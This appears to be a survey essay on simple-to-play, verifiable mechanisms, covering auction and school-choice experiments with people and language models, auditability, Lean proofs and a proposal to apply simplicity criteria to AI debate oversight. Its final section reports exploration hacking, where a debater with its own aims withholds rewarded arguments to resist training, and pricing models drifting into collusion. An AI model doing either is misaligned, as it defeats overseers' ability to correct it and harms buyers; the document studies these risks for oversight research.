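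### Tentative and final picks

Bó and Hakimov (2024) studied matching procedures that ask for one choice at a time but are not OSP. In these "pick-an-object" mechanisms, each person picks from a menu. If the procedure later rejects her pick, she picks again from a smaller menu. Because of this risk, picking her favourite is not obviously dominant.

They applied the idea to serial dictatorship and top trading cycles, a procedure in which people with priority for different objects can trade them. Top trading cycles has no OSP version under some patterns of priorities. The table gives the rates of honest play that Zhang reports.

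| Outcome rule | Ranked list | Tentative picks | OSP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | 72% | 75% | 98% |
| Top trading cycles, where an OSP version exists | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| Top trading cycles, where none exists | 35% | 55% | – |

Under serial dictatorship, replacing lists with tentative picks made no significant difference to honesty, but the OSP version raised it by another 23 percentage points. This is the best evidence that obviousness helps on its own. In top trading cycles, about half of the total gain came from asking for one pick at a time. The last row shows that asking for one pick at a time can help even where an OSP mechanism is impossible.

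A designer may care more about what people end up with than about honesty. Under serial dictatorship, people received objects they liked significantly better with tentative picks than with lists, and the OSP version brought no further improvement. Zhang takes this to suggest that the mistakes people still made with tentative picks often did not affect what they received.

### Seven right decisions in a row

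In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) found that an OSP mechanism did not improve outcomes even over direct reporting. In their experiment, two people divided 20 units of a good. Each had an ideal amount and earned 20 points minus the difference between that amount and the amount she received.

The target rule gives each person 10 units if both want more than 10 or both want less. Otherwise, one person gets her ideal amount and the other takes the rest. The person who gets her ideal is the one who wants less than 10 if their ideals add up to more than 20, and the one who wants more than 10 if they add up to less. With ideals of 17 and 5, for example, the division is 15 and 5. When people report their ideals directly, honesty is a dominant strategy but not an obviously dominant one.

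In the OSP version, both people start with 10 units and ask for 9, 10 or 11. If one asks for 9 and the other for 11, the division moves one unit per round in that direction until either person stops it. A person who moves towards her ideal never ends up further from it, and she can't get closer by departing from this plan. The mechanism also meets Pycia and Troyan's stricter one-step test.

A third version used direct reports again, but the two people could see each other's provisional reports and the resulting division while they decided. Only their final reports counted.

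| Version | Reached the intended division | Played honestly throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reports | 48.7% | 35.3% |
| OSP | 43.8% | at most 45.7% |
| Direct reports with live feedback | 73.6% | 50.3% |

The OSP version did slightly worse than plain direct reports. The difference is not statistically significant, but the theory predicted that the OSP version would do clearly better. People chose well at individual steps, following the dominant strategy in 68% of their decisions, and did better at the steps that are simplest under Pycia and Troyan's theory. But they had to choose well several times. With ideals of 16 and 4, the division has to move six times and then stop. Someone who gets each decision right 90% of the time will get all seven right less than half the time. Brown and colleagues found that people struggled most with the first decision and with stopping at the right point.

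Direct reporting also allowed more harmless mistakes than the OSP version. When both people want less than 10 or both want more, over half of all possible pairs of reports lead to the right division. In other cases there is less room for error, but one person can often misreport without changing the division. With ideals of 13 and 3, for instance, the second person can report anything from 0 to 7 as long as the first is honest.

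The strong result for live feedback comes from only 24 people, and the sessions with the OSP version took place in 2021, more than three years after the others, so the comparison is tentative. The OSP version made honest choices more common without improving what people received, a pattern similar to Bó and Hakimov's. Live feedback did improve what people received, and it may also explain much of the advantage of clock auctions.

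### AI models on the clock

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran similar auctions with language models as the bidders. Three bidders competed for an object, and each was assigned a random value for it between $0 and $49. In the clock version, the price rose 50 cents at a time, and bidders did not learn when others left. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's value.

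| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The models bid too low, while people usually bid too high, but all four models played better with the clock. The clock also eliminated most of the very large errors, of $10 or more, that some models made with sealed bids. Each auction was played only once and bidders could not see when others dropped out, so the models could not have improved through the kinds of feedback that helped people. The comparison still does not isolate the effect of obviousness, because a clock also replaces one open-ended question with a series of yes-or-no questions.

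Zhu and colleagues also tested an OSP version of deferred acceptance, which is possible only when school priorities have a special structure. Claude got 8.2% of its decisions wrong and Gemma 1.4%, while the other two models made no errors. These figures are not comparable with the errors in ranked lists, because a student who gets a place at the first school she chooses never reveals how she would rank the rest.

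Shah and colleagues found a similar advantage for clock auctions. GPT-4o's average error fell from 10.7% of the average correct bid with sealed bids to 0.8% with an open clock and 0.5% with a clock that hid rivals' exits. Unlike people, GPT-4o did no worse when it couldn't see rivals leave. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved, but each had enough data in only one of the two clock formats, and only 46 bids in that format.

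Shah and colleagues kept the sealed-bid rules but told the models to think of a bid as the price at which they would drop out of an auction with a rising price clock. The results were mixed. This description nearly halved GPT-4o's error, from 11.8% to 6.2%, and slightly reduced Claude's, but it raised Gemini's from 5.0% to 9.3%. Gemini had the least to gain because it started as the most accurate of the three, but that does not explain why it got worse.

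### Prompts that help and prompts that harm

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether brief advice could replace a change of format. In the sealed-bid auction, advice that included the line "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay" reduced the average size of the error from $3.20 to $1.95. A longer prompt that described what happens after winning and after losing reduced it to $1.29.

In deferred acceptance, the advice was that "rejections only redirect, never eliminate", and that a ranking affects the order in which schools consider a student but not whether they do. The share of school pairs that the models ranked in the wrong order fell from 4.2% to 0.2%. The evidence from the auctions is weaker, because both effects there are statistically significant as planned comparisons but not after correcting for all twenty prompts in the study.

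The exact wording of the description matters. Zhu and colleagues also tried a version in which rivals' bids set a "price to win", which had failed with human bidders. It failed with these models too, leaving an average error of $3.55.

Prompting the models to think about their opponents mostly made them play worse. When Zhu and colleagues asked the models what the other bidders would do and whether this should affect their own bids, the average error rose from $3.16 to $3.93, and all four models got worse. In deferred acceptance, asking what others expected the model to do raised the error rate from 4.2% to 9.1%. Gemma's rose from 2.6% to 14.3%.

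Prompting models to plan ahead did not help either. One prompt asked which school the model would apply to after a first rejection, and whether this should change its ranking. The error rate rose to 7.8%, mainly because of GPT-4o and Gemma. Zhu and colleagues suspect that such prompts lead models to consider strategies they cannot fully work out. A model loses nothing by ignoring the other participants, because the honest answer is best whatever they do.

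One prompt about opponents was an exception. It told the models that everyone was rational and knew that everyone else was, then asked whether all rational bidders would converge on one strategy. Errors fell to $2.13, and the models wrote less about their opponents. The prompt may have helped because its question implies that a single best strategy exists.

### Better bids without better explanations

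Before each auction decision, the models wrote a plan, typically of about 70 words. Zhu and colleagues searched 21,990 of these plans for signs that the model understood the auction, such as a correct statement of the payment rule or a reason honest bidding was safe.

The models' bids largely followed their plans, and when a plan named a dollar amount, the bid almost always matched it closely. But the plans often contained reasoning suited to a different auction. Most commonly, the plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays her own bid. This kind of intention appeared in GPT-4o's plans at similar rates under all three payment rules: 66% for first-price auctions, 68% for second-price auctions and 60% for third-price auctions.

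When Zhu and colleagues told the models that a bid determines whether one wins but not what one pays, the bids improved. However, none of the 600 plans written afterward repeated the point, and the models stated the payment rule correctly no more often. Telling the models to consider the worst case for each bid raised the share of plans that discussed worst cases from 2% to 43%, but the bids were no better on average. None of the prompts the researchers tested clearly improved both the bids and the explanations.

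With the clock, Claude also exited closer to its value when its plan stated the rule of staying in until the price reached that value. Its exits were off by $0.27 on average when the plan stated the rule and by $0.43 when it did not. Both errors are far smaller than its usual error with sealed bids.

The models may still have understood the auction. The main measure was a search for key phrases in their plans, which can miss a point made in unexpected words, and a short plan may not reveal the computation behind a bid. A second language model, which read a sample of the plans using a broader definition, found that 2.7% of them explained why honesty was safe. But the results do show that the plans can't be used to judge whether a change of format or wording has worked. The only reliable test was to compare the bids with the known best bid.

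People can show the reverse pattern. Zhu and colleagues report that in an experiment on deferred acceptance by Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), a description designed to show why it is best to rank honestly significantly improved people's understanding of the reason, but only modestly affected the rankings they submitted.

### Where the benefit disappears

Zhu and colleagues chose models that could follow the rules but still made enough mistakes to study. All four are far weaker than the best models of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what a current system needs.

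An appendix to *Engineering Simplicity* covers GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their average error in the ordinary sealed-bid auction was three cents, so there was nothing to correct by using the prompts that had helped the weaker models or by describing the auction as a clock. These models also explained themselves better. About 45% of their plans gave a reason why honest bidding was safe, and more than half of GPT-5's plans argued formally that it was a dominant strategy.

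Shah and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-5-mini. Its average error with sealed bids was 1.4% of the average correct bid, compared with 8% to 11% for the three larger models that did not use extended reasoning. In the clock auctions, it stated the dominant strategy immediately and never completed the price-by-price procedure, so there were no bids to record. Llama-3-8B had an average error of 53% with sealed bids, and the few clock bids it produced were even less accurate. The clock helped models that could follow the procedure but could not reliably work out the correct sealed bid.

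Strong models could still make mistakes if they misread the rules. The "price to win" description, which had made little difference to the weaker models, raised Claude Sonnet 5's average error from zero to $8.70. In 145 plans, most of them written under this description, the model correctly derived the best bid for a first-price auction (two thirds of its value with three bidders), but it was not playing in one. The description also made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse but did not affect the two GPT-5 models. Even in the clock auction, Claude Sonnet 5 dropped out an average of $2.12 from its value under one wording of the rules.

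None of these experiments trained a model on the game, as developers would train a debater. Shah and colleagues showed models the results of earlier auctions and found no meaningful learning, but this did not update the models' weights.

GPT-5-mini had more trouble when Shah and colleagues tested it in auctions where the object is worth the same to everyone but each bidder has only a rough estimate of its value. The bidder who overestimates most tends to win, so each bidder has to allow for what winning would reveal about the others' estimates. GPT-5-mini's errors rose to 15% under second-price rules and 30% under first-price rules. The lack of a dominant strategy does not explain these errors by itself, because the model bid almost perfectly in first-price auctions where bidders knew their own values. Zhu and colleagues note that in tasks without a dominant strategy, prompts to plan ahead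 or think about opponents might be useful instead of distracting.

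## Simple to play, simple to verify and simple to explain

A mechanism that is easy to play well may be hard to verify, and vice versa. For example, a bidder can know that an honest bid is her best one but be unable to check whether the auctioneer charged her the right price. Being easy to explain is a separate property, because a rule that fits in one sentence may still give people good reason to lie.

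The first-price auction, in which the winner pays her own bid, is easy to explain and its price is easy to check, but a bidder has to guess what her rivals will do. In Vickrey's auction she doesn't have to guess, but she can't check the price.

### An invented second bid

In a second-price auction, an auctioneer who has read the sealed bids can invent a bid just below the highest one. If the winner bid $3.50 and the best rival bid was $2.50, the auctioneer can charge her $3.49 instead of $2.50. She sees exactly what she would see in an honest auction where a rival had bid $3.49.

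Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, study an auctioneer who deals with each bidder in private, as if by telephone. The auctioneer can break the rules as long as every bidder's experience has an innocent explanation, meaning that it could also have happened if the auctioneer had followed the rules. A mechanism is credible if the auctioneer still does best by following the rules. Akbarpour and Li cite a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was considerably lower. They also quote an industry newsletter about online advertising auctioneers who raised the minimum price after the bids came in.

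The first-price auction is credible because the winner knows what she should pay. In the ascending clock auction, the auctioneer can also invent rivals without the bidder knowing, but the auction is credible because the auctioneer doesn't know how high she will bid. Suppose the auctioneer has no use for the object and thinks each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $4. If the last rival leaves at $2.50, selling now brings in $2.50 for certain. If the auctioneer pretends that someone is still bidding and raises the price to $3, the remaining bidder stays with probability 2/3, so the expected revenue falls to $2. In the second-price sealed-bid auction, the auctioneer takes no such risk, having already read her bid of $3.50.

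The argument depends on a well-chosen minimum price, which is $2 in this example. If the auctioneer had promised to sell from $1 and only one bidder remained at that price, inventing a rival to push the price to $2 would raise expected revenue from $1 to $1.33.

Akbarpour and Li prove that a revenue-maximising auction cannot be strategy-proof, credible and limited to a single round of sealed bids all at once, at least when only the winner pays and bidders' values are independent and similarly distributed. For honest bidding to be a dominant strategy, the winner's price has to depend on other people's bids, and with sealed bids the auctioneer knows all of them before naming the price. The first-price auction is not strategy-proof, the second-price auction is not credible, and the ascending auction takes more than one round.

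Advertising auctions take milliseconds, which is too short for an ascending-price auction. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) reports that major advertising exchanges switched from second-price to first-price auctions because their customers wanted transparency. The switch made bidding harder but let bidders check the price. The paper proposes a way to avoid this trade-off with cryptography. Bidders first submit locked bids that they cannot change and the auctioneer cannot read, then unlock them in a second round. The auctioneer would therefore have to invent any fake bid before seeing the real ones. Bidding honestly is a dominant strategy, and the auctioneer cannot profit from cheating, provided that nobody can break the encryption.

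Credibility can also disappear when the auctioneer knows something the bidders don't. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, find that even the first-price auction is not credible if the auctioneer has a private cost of selling. Publicly announcing the minimum price restores credibility, unless the auctioneer can make a deal with a bidder beforehand. The ascending auction is credible even when such deals are possible.

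### Who can expose a false result

Many false results come from mistakes or rule-breaking by administrators, or from faulty software, rather than from a greedy auctioneer. *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2023) describes an official audit in Chicago in which nearly 6,900 of more than 18,200 elementary school admissions failed. Many principals did not know all the rules, and others knowingly broke them, including one who improperly admitted her own four children. *Credibility in School Choice* (Sirguiado and Xie, 2026) reports that a new computer system in Gothenburg miscalculated distances to schools in 2020 and misassigned nearly 450 students.

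Grigoryan and Möller measure how many participants would have to combine their information to expose such a departure from the rules, whatever its cause. A mechanism's auditability index is the smallest number n such that, whenever an outcome departs from the rules, some group of at most n participants can tell from their own reports and results that the rules could not have produced it.

The index is two for the first-price auction. A winner who is overcharged notices on her own, and if the object goes to a lower bidder, the winner and the highest bidder can find out by comparing bids. For the second-price auction the index is the total number of bidders, because anyone left out of the comparison could be the person who bid $3.49.

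School admissions show the same contrast. Suppose three schools each have one place. Ana lists North first and South second, Ben lists South first and North second, and Cora lists East first. North gives priority to Ben, then Cora, then Ana. South gives priority to Ana, then Cora, then Ben. East puts Cora first. Deferred acceptance gives all three students their first choice.

Now an official swaps Ana and Ben. They compare their lists and places but can't prove a mistake, because Cora might have listed North first and East second. She would then have displaced Ana at North, Ana would have displaced Ben at South, and Ben would have displaced Cora at North, sending her to East. Ana and Ben would have ended up where they are now. They need Cora's list to rule this out. In a shorter paper, *Auditability in School Choice*, Grigoryan and Möller extend the example to any number of students, each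 of whom could have set off such a chain. The students can detect the swap only if all of them compare lists.

Ana and Ben could prove the error by themselves under immediate acceptance, also known as the Boston mechanism. This mechanism permanently fills each school's places with students who listed it first before considering those who listed it second, so North could never turn down Ana, who listed it first, and admit Ben, who listed it second.

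Sönmez (2024), in *Minimalist Market Design*, calls the Boston mechanism "one of the simplest direct mechanisms one can imagine for school choice". He adds that its simple mechanics also give students strong incentives to misrepresent their preferences. If a student lists a popular school first and doesn't get in, her second choice may already be full of students who listed it first, so she may do better to put her second choice at the top.

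| Mechanism | Honesty is dominant | Honesty is obviously dominant | Group needed to expose any departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price sealed bids | no | no | two people |
| Second-price sealed bids | yes | no | everyone |
| Immediate acceptance | no | no | two people |
| Deferred acceptance | yes | generally no | everyone |
| Serial dictatorship, picking in turn | yes | yes | two people |

Serial dictatorship is easy to play and to check, but it uses a single order of students for all schools, so it cannot respect schools' different priorities.

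Sirguiado and Xie seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the two school mechanisms. They find deferred acceptance more credible than immediate acceptance, however much the district publishes. The results differ because the two papers assume that students have different information. Grigoryan and Möller's students share their lists and priorities with one another. Sirguiado and Xie's students know everyone's priorities and can see some or all of the placements, but not other people's lists. If such a student sees someone with lower priority at a school she would have preferred, she knows that deferred acceptance could not have produced that placement. Immediate acceptance could have, because the other student might have listed the school higher.

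Sirguiado and Xie also count only departures that benefit at least one student, because their concern is favouritism. Swapping Ana and Ben leaves both worse off, so it doesn't count. By this standard, a district that uses deferred acceptance and publishes every placement cannot cheat undetected, at least when priorities involve no hidden lottery. If students see only their own placements, which Sirguiado and Xie think is closer to current practice, deferred acceptance does worse than top trading cycles. A district could therefore make its admissions easier to check by publishing more, without changing the rule or how anyone should fill in a list.

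### Checking that honesty pays

An operator can follow the rules exactly and still be wrong about them, as Google and the American medical match were when they told participants that honesty was the best strategy. Checking such a claim means examining the rules themselves, which Golowich and Li showed can be very hard for a computer when the rules come in compressed form. Showing that a mechanism is not strategy-proof is much easier, because one example of a profitable lie is enough and anyone can check it quickly. There is no known general way to give an equally short proof that no such lie exists.

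In *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, Brânzei and Procaccia (2014) propose using only mechanisms for which a computer can quickly check that no one gains by lying, and ask how much this restriction worsens the outcomes. Their test case is a town choosing where along a road to put a public facility, such as a library, when each resident wants it close to home.

Suppose three residents live at kilometres 4, 6 and 11. One rule puts the library at the average of the reported positions, which is kilometre 7. This rule is easy to explain, but the first resident can bring the library to kilometre 6 by claiming to live at kilometre 1. Another rule puts the library at the median, or middle, reported position, which is kilometre 6. Under this rule the first resident can't gain by lying, because any claim below 6 leaves the library where it is and any claim above 6 moves it further away from her.

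Brânzei and Procaccia write each rule as a decision tree, a sequence of comparisons between reported positions that ends in a location for the library. Their algorithm checks, for each pair of endpoints, whether a resident could gain by lying about her position to move the result from one to the other. The time this takes grows as a fixed power of the size of the tree and the number of residents. But any such check has to look at every endpoint, so it remains impractical for a huge tree.

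This rules out the median for a large town, because its tree has too many branches. Even under the best honest rules with trees of manageable size, the total distance to the library can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows in proportion to n/log n, where n is the number of residents. If the town allows randomness, however, it can use the median position of a random sample of residents, which keeps the expected total distance as close to the minimum as the designer likes. This rule is still honest, whichever residents it selects.

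The few lines above prove that the median rule gives residents no reason to lie, however many there are. The algorithm has to examine the whole tree because nobody has given it a proof. If the designer supplies a proof with the mechanism, the checker has much less to do.

### Showing why honesty is safe

Organisers often ask participants to trust their claims about a mechanism. According to Gonczarowski and colleagues, the American medical match once introduced a video about its algorithm by mentioning that the underlying research had won a Nobel Prize. Li recounts that Google also advertised its auction as based on "Nobel Prize-winning economic theory", although honest bidding was not a dominant strategy in it. A participant who knew only about the prizes could not have told which organiser to believe.

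Gonczarowski and colleagues suggest describing the rules so that the reason for honesty is plain. A menu description presents a mechanism to one participant at a time. It first uses only the other participants' reports to work out her menu, the set of places she could get. It then gives her the place on the menu that she ranked highest. Her own report can't change the menu, and an honest ranking gets her the best place on it. This argument works for any menu description, however complicated the menu is to calculate.

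For deferred acceptance, the calculation first leaves the participant out, then runs the procedure in reverse, with schools making offers to students. Her menu is every school that either ends up with nobody or ranks her above the student it ends up with. Without Ana, Ben goes to South, Cora goes to East and North stays empty. North would take Ana, and South ranks her above Ben, but East ranks Cora above her. Ana's menu is therefore North and South, and she gets North because she listed it first.

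The menu is easier to find for top trading cycles. The organiser carries out every trade that doesn't involve Ana, and whatever remains is her menu. The order of the trades doesn't affect the final result, so this is the usual procedure with her turn postponed. The menu description also proves that the usual procedure is strategy-proof.

Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that no similarly small change works for deferred acceptance. The usual procedure reads each applicant's list from the top and records only one provisional matching. Any version that reads the lists this way and reveals one applicant's menu while placing everyone needs records that grow with the square of the number of applicants, which is nearly as much as copying out everybody's full list.

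A menu description also leaves out things that the usual description makes clear. In Ana's description, Ben's place at South is hypothetical, and she can't learn from it where he really goes. If Ana and Ben each read only their own description, neither can see why the district will never promise the same place to both of them. Gonczarowski and colleagues note that this might affect how far some participants trust the mechanism. An auditor checking for impossible assignments would do better with the usual description. The experiments with bidders who learned that their rivals' bids set the price also showed that participants may not act on a better explanation.

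### Hard computation behind an easy check

The US spectrum auction gave television stations an easy decision, but few could have repeated the calculations behind the offers they received. Part of that work is much easier to check than to do. Once the software has found channels for all the stations staying on air, anyone with a computer can check that no two stations that might interfere share a channel. If the software reports that no assignment exists, there may be no comparably short way to check that result.

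Cryptography lets people check rules without seeing them. Grigoryan and Möller mention work by Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) on zero-knowledge mechanisms, which participants can trust even though the operator reveals nothing about the rules. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A seller could commit to an auction's rules in encrypted form, prove that honest bidding is a dominant strategy under them, and later prove that the result followed from them, all while keeping the minimum price secret. Bidders could easily decide what to bid and reliably check the result, but nobody could explain to them how the auction worked.

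Mathematicians have a similar arrangement in proof assistants, programs that check proofs written in a formal language. The most widely adopted is Lean, introduced in 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where researchers rely on far more results than they could verify themselves.

Lean can check very long proofs because only a small part of it has to be correct. That part is a trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, lecture notes *Lean*). It confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic, whether a mathematician, a search program or a language model wrote it. Anyone who doubts the kernel can export the proof and check it with a separate program (de Moura, 2026, talk *Lean*). De Moura, who created Lean, gives the example of Alexeev and Mixon, who solved a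 problem with a $1,000 prize from the mathematician Paul Erdős and used ChatGPT to write the Lean proof. Readers don't have to trust ChatGPT to accept the result, but they may not learn much about why it is true, because even an easily checked proof can be nearly impossible to follow.

### Whether the statement says what was meant

Once Lean has checked a theorem, people can know that the formal statement is true without going through the proof line by line, but someone still has to read the statement.

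Suppose an author wants to prove the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. The author writes that for every number n, there are primes p and q, both larger than n, that differ by at most 2. Lean will accept a short proof of this because the statement allows p and q to be the same prime. The proof is correct, but it shows only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid had already proved.

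Definitions can cause the same trouble. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0. These conventions are convenient for programming, but a formula copied from a paper may not mean what its author intended. Reading the statement and the definitions behind it is usually far less work than reading the proof, but the reader must know what the theorem was supposed to say.

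A machine-checked proof about a mechanism would have the same limits. For example, a Lean proof that Vickrey's auction is strategy-proof would show that no bidder can gain by changing her own bid. If the only two bidders value the object at $3.50 and $2.50 and both bid honestly, the first wins and pays $2.50. She could instead pay her rival $1 to bid nothing and get the object for free, which would leave both of them better off. The theorem would still be true, because it doesn't cover bribes. An auditor worried about collusion would have to notice that gap, and would also have to check that the auction software followed the rules in the proof.

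### A count that any citizen can check

German law holds elections to a stricter standard than verifiability by experts. The Library of Congress reported in *Germany* (2009) that 39 voting districts used electronic voting machines in the 2005 federal election. The Interior Ministry had to approve both the construction and the use of these machines, according to the Bundeswahlleiterin, Germany's Federal Returning Officer.

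Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". It based this on the principle that elections are public, and allowed exceptions only where other constitutional interests justify them. The ministry's approval could not replace a check by citizens. Under this standard, a cryptographic proof of the result would not be enough if only cryptographers could assess it.

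Voters could not easily expose a false count by telling each other how they voted. Suppose 51 of 101 voters choose Yes and the machine reports a majority for No. If only 50 Yes voters came forward, the reported result could still be correct, so all 51 would have to, and because the ballot is secret, they couldn't prove how they had voted. With paper ballots, a bystander can watch the count without knowing who cast which vote.

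The court did not ban complex machinery. In *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany*, the National Democratic Institute explains that a machine could meet the standard if it also recorded each vote outside electronic storage, so that voters, election officials or the public could check the result. The institute adds that the judgment effectively ended Germany's use of electronic voting, and that there had been no further moves to adopt machines that met the standard.

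## The argument for carrying the criterion over to AI oversight

Some economists now work on AI oversight, but they have mostly applied other parts of economics to it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of a British government research agenda, lists open problems for them. One is under what assumptions debate fails when an AI system chooses what to reveal. Another is whether debaters with limited reasoning would behave differently if researchers modelled the limits as something other than a shortage of computing power. This second problem is close to Li's concerns, but the agenda doesn't mention obvious strategy-proofness.

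The UK AI Security Institute also funds such work. Its grant programme chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, and total funding has reached £27 million (*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). One grant went to Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues to study the rules and incentives around deployed AI systems. It supported *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), which develops a theory of how to reward AI systems when the designer knows neither their aims nor their abilities. The paper compares the designer to an auctioneer, who can raise revenue without knowing how a bidder's brain works.

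*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, lists research on simplicity and research on AI participants as separate lines of work. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), comes closest to combining them. It recommends OSP mechanisms for language-model agents and gives the example of an AI assistant that interprets regulations for a firm, its regulators and its auditors.

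Guo's proof that the usual alternative fails is faulty, though. It uses a generalisation of Vickrey's pricing rule with the sign of the payment reversed, so a bidder who beat a rival bid of $2.50 would receive $2.50 instead of paying it. Honest bidding fails under that rule, but not under Vickrey's. The recommendation also concerns only the agents that play, not the people who judge them or check the protocol. Nobody appears to have applied OSP to an oversight protocol, so carrying the criterion over is still a proposal.

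### From auctions to oversight in five steps

The argument for it could run as follows:

1. A protocol keeps its guarantee only if those who take part behave as its designer assumed.
2. They behave that way reliably only if they can recognise what they should do.
3. The simplicity criterion picks out the protocols in which they can.
4. AI oversight depends on people with limited reasoning power.
5. So, other things being equal, developers should prefer the simpler protocol.

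Step 1 is nearly true by definition, since a theorem covers only the cases that meet its assumptions. *How to Avoid Debate* points out that debate assumes two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful, and that this may not be realistic. If one debater is much weaker, the theorems about debate no longer apply.

The verdict may still be right, because a mechanism can produce the intended outcome even when participants' mistakes mean that outcome is no longer guaranteed. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, pairs often reached the intended division even though someone had misreported.

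### Honest play without recognition

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that a strategy-proof mechanism doesn't ensure that participants recognise, trust or follow the honest strategy. Step 2 assumes that participants won't follow this strategy reliably unless they recognise it, though both AI systems and people can sometimes do so.

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. If honest debaters win more often, training can make a model honest even if it can't explain why honesty wins. But reward can also lead to unwanted behaviour. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* reports that language models that set prices end up charging above competitive levels, though nobody tells them to collude. Simpler learning algorithms had done the same.

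Simple incentives may help even a learner that works by trial and error and doesn't understand the mechanism. In Vickrey's auction, a bidder who values the object at $3.50 and bids $5 makes a profit whenever the best rival bid is below $3.50. Trial and error then reinforces the bid of $5, although an honest bid would have earned just as much. If the best rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10, bidding $5 costs her only about 11 cents per auction on average, so she could play for a long time without noticing the loss.

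In the clock auction, agreeing to pay $4 never earns her a profit, so a lucky streak can't make the mistake look good. The same is true of any obviously dominant strategy, because a learner who departs from it can never earn more than honest play from that point on would have earned. Li and colleagues make a related argument for ordinary dominance. They designed a debate protocol in which both debaters have dominant strategies, and they argue that training is much more stable when the best strategy is the same against every opponent. In an earlier protocol, the best reply to a dishonest debater depended on how that debater lied.

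A model learns from reward only during training. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) distinguishes training methods that make honesty a model's best policy from mechanisms that catch false statements when the model is in use. If developers add a new mechanism of the second kind without further training, the model has to work out its best strategy from the rules, much as a first-time bidder does.

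If an AI system has aims of its own, its ability to recognize what a mechanism rewards could even do harm. A debater that knows which arguments training would reward can avoid making them, so that training never strengthens them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, call this exploration hacking and know of no robust way to rule it out. A model that cares about something other than its reward might use its understanding to resist training, whereas economists usually assume that bidders who understand an auction will use that understanding to earn more.

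People can also follow the right strategy on trust. An applicant who ranks programmes honestly because the organiser recommends it does as well as one who can prove that honesty is best. But the advice may be wrong, as it once was in the American medical match, and those who follow it can't tell, so someone else has to understand the mechanism for them. Step 2 is therefore too strong. Participants can recognise the right strategy themselves, learn it from reward, or take it from someone who has checked it. A simple protocol mainly makes it easier to recognise.

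### Why the test doesn't fit a fallible judge

Li's test leaves out difficulties other than contingent reasoning, such as finding the honest answer. Zhu and colleagues caution that their results from auctions and matching do not show that the same changes would help in unrelated tasks.

Applied literally, the test also rules out almost every protocol with a human judge. Suppose a debater receives 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and the judge occasionally rules against honest debaters and occasionally in favour of dishonest ones. The worst result of honesty is then 0 and the best result of lying is 1, so honesty isn't obviously dominant. This holds whether the judge errs once in a thousand debates or nearly half the time. A win-or-lose protocol can pass the test only if honest debaters always win or dishonest debaters always lose.

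A more useful version would average over the judge's errors. Suppose an honest debater wins at least 80% of the time against any opponent, and a dishonest one wins at most 30% of the time against any opponent. A debater could then see that honesty wins more often just by comparing those two numbers, without considering what the opponent will do. This is still a demanding condition, because a lie may go unanswered if the opponent is weak or says nothing, and a dishonest debater could then win far more than 30% of the time, even before a careful judge.

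### Players, judges and auditors

Oversight depends on people with limited reasoning power, but most of them are not players. Li's test concerns participants who want a good outcome for themselves. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the human in debate as a passive judge, in contrast to its own model, where the human is an active player.

Some judges do have a stake, and the original test makes sense for them. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* models annotators who choose how much effort to put in and whether to report truthfully. Suppose two annotators each earn a dollar whenever their verdicts agree. If one approves everything unread, the other loses the dollar by reporting a real flaw. Careful, honest work is therefore not a dominant strategy here, so it can't be an obviously dominant one.

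A judge who gains nothing from either verdict has no incentives to recognise, but does have to rule correctly. An auditor makes no moves in the protocol at all. A simplicity criterion for oversight therefore has to differ for each party, and could look like this:

| Party | What should be easy | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Finding out, by reasoning or through training, that honesty does better than any alternative | Compare their answers with known correct answers |
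| Judges | Answering each question they face correctly, even when an AI system is trying to mislead them | Give them cases with known answers, argued by systems that earn rewards for misleading them |
| Auditors | Checking that the guarantee follows from its assumptions and that the assumptions hold for the system in use | Plant errors in the supporting argument and see whether auditors find them |

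The tests in the last column measure what people and systems do, not whether they say they understand. The experiments with auctions and matching showed that people can say they understand a mechanism and still act wrongly, or act correctly without saying they understand it.

Li and colleagues build something like the judge's criterion into their protocol. One debater splits a claim into smaller claims, and a fixed rule combines the answers. People must be able to verify easily that this rule gives the right result whenever the smaller answers are right. To make this possible, the rule may reject a correct breakdown that is too hard to check. The protocol therefore excludes some valid arguments, but people can follow how the remaining ones fit together.

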